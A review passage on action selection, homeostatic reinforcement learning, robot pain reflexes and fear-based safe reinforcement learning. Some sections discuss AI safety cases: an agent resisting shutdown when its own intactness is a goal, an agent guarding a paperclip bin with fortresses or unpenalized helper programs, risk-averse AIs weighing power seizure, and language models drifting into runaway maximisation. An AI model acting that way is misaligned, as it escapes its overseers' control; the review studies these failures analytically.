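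Tyrrell's first version of the free-flow hierarchy added up the preferences, as in the fourth column. Movements collected support from nearly every drive at once, while eating and mating had support from only one, so the animal spent its whole life moving and scored zero. Part of the problem was double counting. If an animal can see one food source and remembers another in the same direction, hunger supports that move twice, although the first meal may remove the need for the second. Tyrrell's final rule gives a value between the sum and the largest single preference. The last column uses a simple rule of this kind, the value halfway between the two. If the fruit tree were worth only 0.45 to each drive, north-east would still win under the sum, at 0.9, but its halfway value would be 0.675, so the animal would go north.

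Tyrrell also added penalties for actions whose benefit is distant or uncertain, so an animal with food in front of it usually eats before looking for more. The winning scheme therefore included much more than free flow.

To test whether free flow mattered, Tyrrell gave the hierarchy that picks a winner at each level the same lower nodes, weights and penalties as the free-flow version. The free-flow version averaged 2.2 more matings, but nearly two-thirds of that lead came from the world with changed movement, and the two were almost level in the world with changed perception. The comparison also did not isolate free flow, because the version that picks winners could not use negative preferences and calculated its drive strengths differently.

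Tyrrell also found some support in animals for combining preferences. Lorenz had described cichlids threatening each other across a territorial border. A fish's tail drove it forward while its front fins paddled in reverse, harder and harder as it entered its rival's territory. The motives to advance and to retreat clearly both act on the muscles. But the tail and fins work against each other, which makes this weak evidence for the approach, and the example doesn't show that the fish benefits.

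### Bryson's retest

In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Joanna Bryson used the same simulated world to test a design that decides early. The program, Edmund, works down a list of priorities: flee, mate, go home if it is late, look around for predators, use whatever food or water is at hand, and sleep. It checks the top of the list at every step, so a predator can interrupt anything else. Below that level, it follows one branch at a time and ignores information relevant only to the others. This resembles Simon's model of a serial processor with an alarm.

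Bryson ran it against Tyrrell's own code for the free-flow hierarchy, first with the normal food supply and then with much less food.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Free flow, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Free flow, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Changed perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Changed navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
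| Changed movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund outscored the free-flow hierarchy in three of the four worlds, but its overall lead was too small to be statistically significant. With scarce food, the overall lead was clear. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds, all but six set to one of four standard values, compared with 264 weights in the free-flow hierarchy. Bryson removed Edmund's one compromise action while trying to improve its score in the world with changed movement.

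So an agent can decide early and still do well, as long as urgent events can interrupt it. Bryson's explanation is that finding a good design is the hard part, and that a programmer, or evolution, finds one more easily when each decision involves less information. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Bryson acknowledges having had a score to beat, and chose six critical thresholds by trying random values in 4,400 runs, which raised the average by 25%. Tyrrell had adjusted the free-flow weights by hand, for a world with more food. The retest compares two finished programs, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

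### Hand-set weights and a narrow measure of success

Tyrrell tried to automate the tuning with genetic algorithms, which breed better settings from the most successful ones, but gave up because the scores were too noisy, some schemes had hundreds of settings, and the best value for each setting depended on the others. For example, if a designer doubles the strength of ten drives, the remaining drives need doubling too. Tyrrell instead tuned each scheme by hand, spending about the same time on each, and warned that small differences in score are weak evidence. The more reliable findings are the large failures that Tyrrell could trace to a cause, such as the runaway loop in Maes's network.

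The choice of score matters just as much. Bryson's first program did nothing except pursue mates. Its animal lived less than half a day on average, yet it scored slightly more than 2, far above Maes's network and not much below Lorenz's reservoirs. By this measure, an animal that dies early can outscore one that lives longer. Weights that maximise matings, or even survival, don't show how a delivery robot or a software agent should balance its own upkeep against the job it does for someone else. A designer who borrows the scheme has to replace the measure and then tune everything again.

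Reinforcement learning has largely replaced this hand-tuning in research on artificial agents. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, argued that researchers had overlooked it as a way to solve action selection. Tyrrell's objection about fatal mistakes is weaker in a simulation, where an agent can die thousands of times while it learns. Tyrrell also noted that the simulated world has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to try one by one. Neural networks reduce this problem by generalising from situations an agent has met to similar ones. By the mid-2010s, they were learning to play dozens of video games from the screen image. Video game designers still often give characters hand-written priorities much like Bryson's, because they want predictable behaviour.

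Even when a simulated creature learns how to behave, someone still has to decide how much a drink is worth relative to a meal or an escape. In reinforcement learning, that judgement goes into the reward function.

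## Hunger and satiety as a reward function: homeostatic reinforcement learning

Tyrrell set the value of a drink relative to a meal by hand, but in a real animal it changes with the state of the body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a formula that calculates the value of food, water or warmth from what the body currently lacks. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this value as its reward.

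The formula combines models of homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Models of homeostasis explain why a deficit makes an animal eat, but not how it learns to find food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explains how the animal learns, but takes the reward as given.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory treats the body's state as a list of numbers, such as temperature and energy, each with its own set point. The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far the whole list is from its set points. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which it lowers D:

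reward = D before − D after

In a simple version, D is the sum of the squared deviations. If an animal is 3 units too cold and 1 unit short of energy, D is 3² + 1² = 10.

| Outcome | Temperature off by | Energy off by | New D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of warming | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| One unit of food | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Two units of food | 3 | 1 (too much) | 10 | 0 |
| Three units of food | 3 | 2 (too much) | 13 | −3 |

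Warming gives more reward than food because the cold is the larger problem. Successive units of warming give rewards of 5, 3 and 1, and a fourth would give a reward of -1 because it would make the animal too hot. This negative reward replaces the separate stopping rule that Simon's programs needed.

The general formula raises each deviation to a power n, sums the results, and takes the m-th root to get D. Keramati and Gutkin show that if n > m > 1, the theory reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour. Below the set point, larger portions are more rewarding, and food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A strong need reduces the value of outcomes that serve other needs, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Animals also prefer a steady supply to a risky one with the same average.

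Needs compete if the drive D is the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deficits, but not if it is the sum of their squares, because each need then contributes a separate term. With the fourth-power formula, a meal that removes an energy deficit of 1 gives a reward of 1 if nothing else is wrong. If the animal is also 3 units too cold, the same meal lowers D only from √82 to √81, a reward of about 0.06.

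Even the sum of squares makes an agent avoid risk. With an energy deficit of 4, two guaranteed units of food give a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. An even chance of four units or none gives a reward of either 16 or 0, which averages 8.

### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that collecting the most reward and keeping the body stable are the same task, provided the agent discounts future rewards. If γ is the discount factor, the total reward is

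(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each D after the first appears twice, with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms, for a path that ends at the set point, gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can raise the total only by reducing the discounted sum of its later deviations, which is in the second bracket.

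Without discounting, γ is 1, the second term vanishes, and every path to the set point yields the same total reward. Suppose one path takes D from 10 to 4 to 0, and another takes it from 10 to 20 to 0. Both yield 10, although the second might kill the animal on the way. With γ at 0.9, the safer path yields 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6 and the dangerous one yields −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8.

The proof concerns discounted deviations, so it allows an agent to neglect the distant future. At γ = 0.9, a deviation 50 steps away has about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. The proof also describes the optimal policy, and a trained agent may learn a different one, as the CoinRun agents did.

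The long view explains behaviour that older drive theories could not, such as an animal deliberately moving away from its set point. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature sharply on the first day, but the drop faded over eight days because the rats learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response.

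Keramati and Gutkin also offer a partial answer to Tyrrell's worry that an animal learning by trial and error would die before it learned. Their simulated agent knows nothing at first and moves at random, but it usually turns back before it has gone far. When it next reaches the same state, it has already learned that moving further away is punishing. An agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. This worked because each action changed the agent's state by only one unit, so it would not protect an animal from a predator that kills in one step.

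### Taste, stomach tubes and overeating

Berridge's rats much preferred milk they could drink to milk piped into the stomach, which seems to contradict a theory in which reward is a fall in need. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and smell, before digestion, how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on that estimate. The body's actual state depends on what the animal absorbs.

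An experiment from 1969 separates the two effects. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The researcher then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. The second group never adopted the yellow key. Other tests showed that water reduced thirst equally by both routes.

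The estimate also explains why Berridge's rats were drawn to the salt lever as soon as they lacked sodium. One version of Keramati and Gutkin's agent predicts what an action will deliver and scores that prediction against its current need, so its preference can change as soon as the need does.

However, an estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes as if it will supply energy but contains none, and animals seek it anyway. Engineers would call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

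Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food. Suppose each unit of food carries a bonus of 4, and drive is the squared deviation from the set point. An agent already at its set point earns 4 − 1 = 3 for one more unit and 4 − 3 = 1 for the next, but would lose 1 on a third, so it stops two units above the set point. In general, a bonus T on portions of size K raises the effective set point by T/(2K).

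An engineer can easily make the same change by accident. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests calculating a penalty for deviations in a machine's internal state and subtracting it from the ordinary task reward. If a robot gets a reward for every parcel and heats up as it works faster, it may settle at a temperature above its set point, even though nobody changed the set point.

### From formula to robots

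Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the work that followed. Researchers have combined the drive-reduction reward with deep neural networks, which let agents learn from camera images and control continuous movements. They have also tried this approach on physical robots. In simulations, agents whose only reward comes from their internal state learn to move their whole bodies because they have to travel to reach food.

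The review also describes cases where the best path to a set point is indirect. An infected animal runs a fever, which moves its temperature away from normal but helps clear the infection. An agent that considers only the next step would never raise its temperature in this way.

Satisfying several needs makes exploration harder, because an agent that has found water has to keep returning to it while it searches for food. In one study the review covers, Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. In complex environments, this worked better than a single learner for all needs. Tyrrell's results had favoured letting all the drives influence the final choice, but those drives had fixed weights and did not learn.

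Gutkin helped create the theory, and the review both surveys and argues for it. It reports that such agents work in a range of settings, but it does not compare them with agents using a well-tuned conventional reward. It also considers extending the theory to money, with a person's financial goals as set points. But if any goal can count as a set point, the theory loses much of its power to predict behaviour.

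### Making one agent's need another's problem

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies and the goal of keeping those bodies within safe limits. They thought this might allow machines to care about what they do, and to have an equivalent of feelings. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked when vulnerable agents would help each other. They defined vulnerability as a loop in which poor internal states make it harder for an agent to look after itself.

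The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

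Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- **None:** the Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy:** it can also see the Partner's energy, but its reward is unchanged.
- **Affective empathy:** it can't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counts as part of its own.
- **Full empathy:** it sees the Partner's energy and half of the Partner's drive counts as its own.

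In the last two conditions, the Possessor's drive is

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Over 20 training runs per condition, only the Possessors with coupled drives kept both agents fed for long. Without coupling, Possessors that could see the Partner's energy did no better than those that couldn't. The Partner's starvation would end the run, but this probably gave an uncoupled Possessor little reason to help, because drive reduction gives no reward for staying fed. With coupling alone, the Possessor passed food often and regardless of need, since it couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry. With full empathy, which combines coupling with sight of the Partner's energy, it passed food mainly when that energy was low.

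In the second task, the Possessor moves along a row of five squares. Food is at the right-hand end and the Partner is stuck at the left, so helping means carrying food past the point where the Possessor could have eaten it. Energy now varies continuously, with a set point of 0, and the run ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1. In the third task, both agents roam a two-dimensional field. Accidents occasionally push an agent's energy below −0.7, where it can't move and only its partner can rescue it. Helping again appeared only with coupling, even though agents in the field had a selfish reason to keep a possible rescuer alive.

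A real animal can't read another's energy level directly, so in a further experiment each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the agent's internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own state from its own expression, then used what it had learned to infer the Partner's state from the Partner's expression. The table gives average run lengths in the five-square task. The ranges cover two ways of presenting the Partner's expression.

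| What the Possessor has | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression only | 342–356 steps | 295–368 steps |
| Coupled drive only | 2,147 steps | 1,628 steps |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 steps | 1,125–1,182 steps |

A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling were in effect leaving it to starve. Coupling helped even with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain. The trained decoder works because both agents turn internal states into expressions in exactly the same way. A machine that used its own states to interpret a person's face could not rely on this match.

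Knowing about another's need did not produce help in any of the three tasks. This is the more useful result for proposals to make AI safe through empathy or parental care, because a system can understand people very well without that understanding affecting its goals. Unsurprisingly, an agent does help when its designer adds half of its partner's drive to its own. Coupling the drives this way leaves the designer to decide how much the partner's need should count. At a weight of 0.5, if both agents are low on energy, the Possessor lowers its own drive twice as much by feeding itself as by feeding the Partner.

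### Does a set point give an agent "enough"?

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, argues that goals with set points are safer than goals an agent can pursue without limit. A standard worry in AI safety is a machine that keeps making paperclips at the expense of everything else. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out that living things don't behave this way, because too much food or warmth works against the need it is meant to meet. Pihlakas therefore recommends giving an agent several bounded objectives. Once it is close to one target, it gains more by pursuing another, so it has less reason to take any of them to an extreme.

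The drive-reduction formula gives this argument some support. An agent with all its variables at their set points has no positive reward left to gain, so it loses nothing if its operators switch it off, while a hungry agent loses the relief it was about to get. But this changes if the designer counts being switched off as a deviation. A robot like the one Man and Damasio proposed, whose goal is to keep itself intact, could have a strong reason to resist.

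The argument also has a weakness, because an agent can never be certain that it has met its goal. Suppose its only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and the bin now holds 100. Someone might steal a few, or the agent might have miscounted. It can reduce these risks by counting again, posting guards or building a fortress around the bin. If a theft would reduce its reward by 100 and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is 1. Guards that cut the chance to 0.01% reduce the expected loss by 0.99, and a fortress that removes the remaining risk of theft reduces it by another 0.01. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the agent stops only if further precautions would lose it more reward than they protect.

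A designer can penalize effort or add other objectives that compete for the agent's time. This works as long as the agent guards the bin itself. But the agent may be able to write a second program that guards the bin and has no penalty for effort. The designer then has to make sure that the agent's other objectives also cover what its programs do.

The curved drive function makes an agent risk-averse, which supports both the argument for set points and the objection to them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that if extra resources are worth less and less to an AI, it may prefer a modest but certain offer to a risky attempt to seize power. An AI that values resources linearly and has an even chance of success would want about half of everything in return for cooperating, while a risk-averse one would accept much less. But a risk-averse agent will also accept a certain loss to avoid an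 unlikely larger one. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point, a 1% chance of being 10 units off gives an expected drive of 1, while a certain deviation of half a unit gives only 0.25. The agent would accept the certain deviation to remove the risk, even though half a unit is five times the average deviation the risk would cause. A set point therefore discourages gambling for more, but it can encourage disproportionate efforts to protect what the agent already has.

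### Language models with two needs

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to bounded goals over time. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple games, with ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current state and its latest rewards as text and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

In one game, two models each had to keep a single internal variable near a target despite random fluctuations, and both largely succeeded. The next game had two such variables, each with a target of 100. The variables were independent and food was unlimited, so each model only had to do the same task for both variables at once. If a variable was too high, the model had to wait without eating.

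Here both models often failed after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to target for about 40 steps, then kept raising one that was already too high, which ended 227 above its target. In another run, it began to increase its consumption for one variable by 5 at almost every step, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99. That variable finished 10,978 above its target, while the other was 3 away.

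In another game, the model could divide ten units of harvest per step between two goals, and each goal gave less reward per unit as its total grew. The best policy was to keep the two totals about equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to one goal from step 11 onwards, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balancing the goals would earn more reward helped considerably but did not always prevent such failures. In the remaining game, the models had to harvest potatoes without depleting the crop. Claude took too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and often cycled pointlessly through the same few amounts.

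Some runs went well throughout, but a model that began to drift usually did not recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of the failures and raw data, but did not report how often the failures occurred overall. Both models were small and dated from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have left the models with a tendency to maximise one thing, or that a model may start to copy the pattern of its own earlier replies. A series such as 15, 20, 25, 30 looks very much like a language model continuing a number sequence. The models didn't strictly need their message history to play these games, so one could test this by removing it. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the better explanation.

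BioBlue doesn't test Pihlakas's main claim, that an agent with bounded goals is safer. The models received a bounded goal in a prompt, and their behaviour stopped matching it. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent has a bounded goal just because its instructions or rewards specify one.

### Who chooses the set points?

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points, such as a mouse's ideal body temperature, and the exponents m and n as results of evolution, which removed animals that kept their bodies at the wrong values. A program has no such history and usually no body, so its designer has to choose which variables it regulates, what their targets are and how steeply the drive rises as the variables move away from those targets.

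Yoshida and Man write that homeostatic variables are not arbitrary because they determine whether the agent can keep functioning. In their simulations, however, this is true because they wrote a rule that ends the run when energy goes too far from 0. A physical robot is closer to an animal because its hardware limits energy, strain on moving parts and heat, all of which the *Interoceptive machine framework* lists among the variables a machine could regulate. The list also includes the machine's internal uncertainty, for which no physical limit supplies a target.

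With this formula, a designer still has to weigh one need against another. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius makes every squared deviation 3.24 times as large, which raises the value of warmth relative to food by the same factor. The choice of units therefore affects the balance between needs, as Tyrrell's hand-set weights do, but is easier to overlook.

Many goals that people give to machines have no natural set point. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to rewards without a known regulatory system, such as novelty and companionship, remains a challenge. The right amount of scientific discovery or customer satisfaction is equally unclear. A designer can pick a number, but an agent gets just as much reward for staying near a badly chosen set point as near a good one, so the designer can't detect the mistake from the reward.

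## Pain and fear as protection: reflexes in robots and learned avoidance in software

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could learn by trial and error because each action moved it only one small step towards danger. Many injuries, such as a burn from a hot pan, happen too quickly for an animal to work out how to respond. Pain protects the animal by triggering a reflex that pulls the body part away, making the animal guard the part while it heals, and teaching it to avoid whatever caused the injury.

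Robot builders have copied the withdrawal reflex quite closely and the guarding of injured body parts more loosely. Pain also teaches people and animals to avoid harm, and the nearest counterpart to this is in software, where an agent learns a penalty for getting close to disaster.

### The withdrawal reflex

When something hurts a person's hand, nerves carry a signal to the spinal cord, which activates the muscles that bend the arm and inhibits those that straighten it. The signal also travels to the brain, but the arm starts to move first. The spinal cord can produce this kind of reflex with little input from the brain. *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* describes people with spinal cord injuries whose leg muscles responded about 250 milliseconds after painful heat. Their responses were more pronounced than those of uninjured people, perhaps because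 the brain normally suppresses the reflex.

A reflex saves time because nerves are slow. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for the fibres that carry "fast" pain, a signal takes a tenth of a second to travel from the foot to the spinal cord. Sending it on to the brain and waiting for a decision would take longer. Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* that human skin also has some much faster pain fibres.

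A stronger stimulus produces a stronger withdrawal reflex. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) draws on an experiment that measured how far volunteers' arms moved. The arm did not measurably move at one or two times a volunteer's pain threshold, but the elbow bent by about 2.3° at three times the threshold and by 6.5° at four times.

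Researchers disagree about how far the human withdrawal reflex adapts to circumstances. Eckert, Riley and colleagues (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, tested ten people with their arms in five positions and found no adaptation. Babayeva and colleagues cite another experiment that found the reflex does adapt to posture. A designer copying the reflex therefore has to choose between conflicting descriptions.

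### Four grades of contact

*An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) describes a system that grades each contact and sets a response for each grade. It simulates a skin two centimetres thick, with three layers of artificial neurons. More neurons fire as an object presses deeper. The system also tracks how fast the object moves, how concentrated the pressure is and how often contact recurs.

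| Grade | Response |
|---|---|
| No pain | Hold position and correct for the disturbance |
| Light | Retract smoothly, then return when contact ends |
| Moderate | Retract faster and further, and take longer to return |
| Severe | Abandon the task, go passive and wait for a person |

In the severe grade, the motors do little more than support the arm's weight, so that further movement doesn't make the damage worse.

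Kuehn and Haddadin tested the controls on a KUKA robot arm, using a commercial fingertip sensor instead of the simulated skin. A person pressed the sensor at different strengths, and the arm gave the intended response in each grade. It also pulled back from a plastic cup of water at about 100 °C, moving every joint by 5° and waiting four seconds before it returned. The tests did not compare the system with ordinary collision handling, so they don't show how much damage the system would prevent.

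The word "pain" claims little here. In an interview with Lehner (2021), Haddadin called artificial pain a technical signal based on sensor data, and added that researchers still have only a rudimentary understanding of the human reflex system. (Experiments on whether language models avoid options described as painful are about preferences, not about protecting a body.)

### Reflexes in electronic skin

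Kuehn and Haddadin's system sends its signals to a central controller, while newer electronic skins do some processing locally. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin that sends ordinary touches to the robot's main computer but responds to intense or persistent pressure without it. Pressure above a set threshold triggers movement directly. According to TechSpot, a robot arm covered in the skin recoiled from excessive pressure.

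The skin also detects its own damage. The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* reports that the skin sends an "all clear" signal every 75 to 150 seconds, and the robot locates damage by detecting which signal is missing. An operator can then replace the broken patch, which attaches with magnets. A cut could go unnoticed for a minute or more, so this check is useful for repair but too slow to trigger an escape. The system can also have trouble with contact at several points at once.

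Pressure that is harmless for a moment may do damage if it continues. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor whose pain signal grows for as long as the pressure lasts. A robot hand pressed at 10 kilopascals for 0.21 seconds did not withdraw, but it did when the same pressure lasted 0.49 seconds. The system then lowered its threshold, and the next time the hand withdrew after 0.06 seconds.

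A built-in reflex can also help when a person is in control. In *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection*, people used a prosthetic hand to touch harmfully hot objects. The typical reaction took 1.93 seconds when they opened the hand themselves and 1.39 seconds when a reflex opened it.

### What 20 milliseconds are worth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexArc*, measured how much reacting faster helps a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning moves the robot and keeps it balanced. The network updates its commands 50 times a second, so up to 20 milliseconds may pass before it can respond to a new touch. Wang and colleagues added a separate path in which pressure patches detect a collision within 5 milliseconds, a program calculates a whole-body withdrawal movement in under 4 milliseconds, and the command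 goes straight to the motors.

The robot then swung its arm down onto a box, with either the normal reflex or the same reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds.

| | Normal reflex | Delayed by 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| First peak of force | 14.25 newtons | 21.64 newtons |
| Impulse (force added up over time) | 0.1225 newton-seconds | 0.2632 newton-seconds |

So the short delay more than doubled the total push. The average wait for an update would be only 10 milliseconds, but the network's computing time and its bias towards smooth movement would add to that.

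This delay comes from the computing cycle, whereas an animal's comes largely from slow nerves. If the controller updated 500 times a second, it would register a touch within 2 milliseconds at most, and a separate reflex would lose much of its speed advantage.

Another difficulty, which a faster controller would not solve, is that the network has learned to correct anything that pushes the robot off its planned movement, including a protective withdrawal. In trials without training to prevent this, the network partly cancelled the reflex. The average withdrawal fell from 11.06 to 6.74 centimetres, and the impulse in the first tenth of a second rose from 3.42 to 4.22 newton-seconds.

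Wang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the reflex movement from the joint positions sent to the network, then adding it back to the network's commands. They also trained the network to give the commands it would have given without a reflex, to stay balanced during the withdrawal, and to walk away afterwards. Without training to walk away, the robot hit the same obstacle again in 88% of trials. The full system still did so in 59%, so withdrawing from an obstacle does not ensure that the robot avoids it afterwards.

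### Copying the movement or its purpose

A reflex also has to move the right part in the right direction, and Babayeva and colleagues tested whether imitating the human arm achieves this. They covered an industrial robot arm with ten air-filled pads. The arm does not react when the air pressure in a pad rises by less than 6 hectopascals. Between 6 and 12 hectopascals, the strength of its withdrawal increases from zero to 35% of the maximum, and it reaches 100% at 20. The 35% comes from the human data, since 2.3° is about 35% of 6.5°, but the pressure thresholds come from trial and error on this robot.

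Fifteen people touched the robot arm, which withdrew in three different ways. In the first, it bent the same four joints by the same amount wherever the person touched it. In the second, it followed the human reflex and moved different joints depending on where the person touched it. In the third, it moved the touched pad directly away from the contact.

The fixed movement felt safest to the participants, by seven votes over the next option, and they found it easy to predict. They chose the direct movement as the most appropriate response to touch, but by only one vote. The human-like version led on none of the measures, and in some postures it moved part of the arm towards the person. The fixed movement could also push the touched pad towards the contact, so it was less safe than it felt.

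The robot arm has different joints and proportions from a human arm, so a movement that withdraws a human hand may not withdraw the robot's. The purpose of the reflex therefore transfers better than the movement. Because the robot's skin sends a reading only every 40 milliseconds, none of these versions of the reflex would be fast enough to soften a hard impact much.

### Guarding an injury

*Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS)* explains that an injury lowers the pressure at which pain begins, so even a light touch makes an animal protect the damaged part. Qiu and colleagues reproduced this in their sensor. At first, a light press of about 4 kilopascals produced little pain signal. After a hard press of 46 kilopascals, the same light press produced a stronger signal if it came 1.4 seconds later, but not if it came 4 seconds later.

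Kuehn and Haddadin's robot takes longer to return after more severe contact, and it doesn't switch to a milder response until it has fully recovered.

The analogy with animals fails here because robots don't heal. An animal guards a sprained leg for days or weeks, and the leg can usually bear weight again by the time the pain fades. A robot's bent joint stays bent until someone repairs it, so if the robot's sensitivity fades on a timer, it will start using the damaged part again. The robot needs a record of the damage that lasts until the repair. A missing signal from a broken skin patch provides one, so it is more useful than a temporary rise in sensitivity.

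### Learning to stay away from disaster

A robot that only has reflexes can hit the same obstacle every day. Reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent learn to avoid such mistakes, but Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents trained with a standard method, DQN, kept repeating their worst ones. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, and the network trains on a store of past experiences. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, examples of them become rare in the store or drop out, and the network forgets what it learned from them. The agent then makes the same mistakes again. A large penalty for each disaster doesn't prevent this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

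A toy task called Adventure Seeker shows how an agent can learn to avoid danger and then lose that ability. A player on a hill can step left or right, and earns more reward the higher it stands, up to 1 per step. If it goes too far right, it falls off the top, so the right policy is to turn back near the edge. A DQN agent learned this quickly, but with further training it ended up always moving right.

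Their remedy, "intrinsic fear", adds a second network that estimates how likely each state is to lead to disaster within a certain number of steps, called the fear radius. After each disaster, the system files the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The second network always trains on equal numbers of both, and it keeps the dangerous examples permanently. The ordinary Q-learning target then becomes

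target = r + γ × (best estimate at the next state) − λF

where F is the second network's output for the next state, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so even an F of 0.1 cost the agent 4, more than it could earn in one step.

| Task | Disaster | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off the hill | Stopped falling within 14 runs |
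| Cart-Pole | Dropping a balanced pole or leaving the screen | Did far better than plain DQN |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | Higher score, similar number of deaths |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | Higher score, fewer deaths |
| Freeway | A car hitting the player | Learned to cross the road, while plain DQN never scored |

Replaying the stored disasters more often did not help a plain DQN agent. The agent seems to need a warning while it can still avoid the disaster. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first used a short fear radius, but in the bad runs the warning came only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. They then lengthened the radius to 20 steps.

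Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent that learns perfectly with the penalty averages at most λε less reward than that policy. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the limit is 0.04. But if the best policy is in dangerous states 5% of the time, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because the average reward can't exceed 1. They imagine a robot barber whose customers prefer a closer shave, so it has to work close to the skin, where the penalty is high.

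### Prices, limits and shields

Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty for danger from the agent's reward, so the agent may still take a risk if the reward is large enough. That may be what happened in Seaquest, where λ was only 0.5 and the agent scored more without dying less often. Safe reinforcement learning now commonly sets a limit instead. The designer assigns penalty points to unsafe events, such as 1 for each collision, and the agent has to maximise its reward while keeping the expected total of these points below a chosen value. Many algorithms still subtract λ times the penalty points from the reward, but they adjust λ during training, raising it if the agent has too many collisions. However, the limit applies to an average, so it can permit a rare catastrophe, and the agent may exceed it during training.

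Another current method, shielding, checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that would break a safety rule. In Adventure Seeker, the rule could forbid stepping right in the top tenth of the hill. The agent would then almost never fall off the top, even during training, and it could not forget the rule. Wang and colleagues group shielding with robot reflexes because both work outside the main policy. However, shielding requires someone to know in advance which actions are unsafe, whereas intrinsic fear only requires a way to recognise a disaster after it has happened.

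*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal reward based on the early development of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. This reward steered agents away from fatal states. When the researchers changed the threshold for activating the fear response, the agents showed a range of behaviour resembling anxiety disorders.

### When the reason for the response has gone

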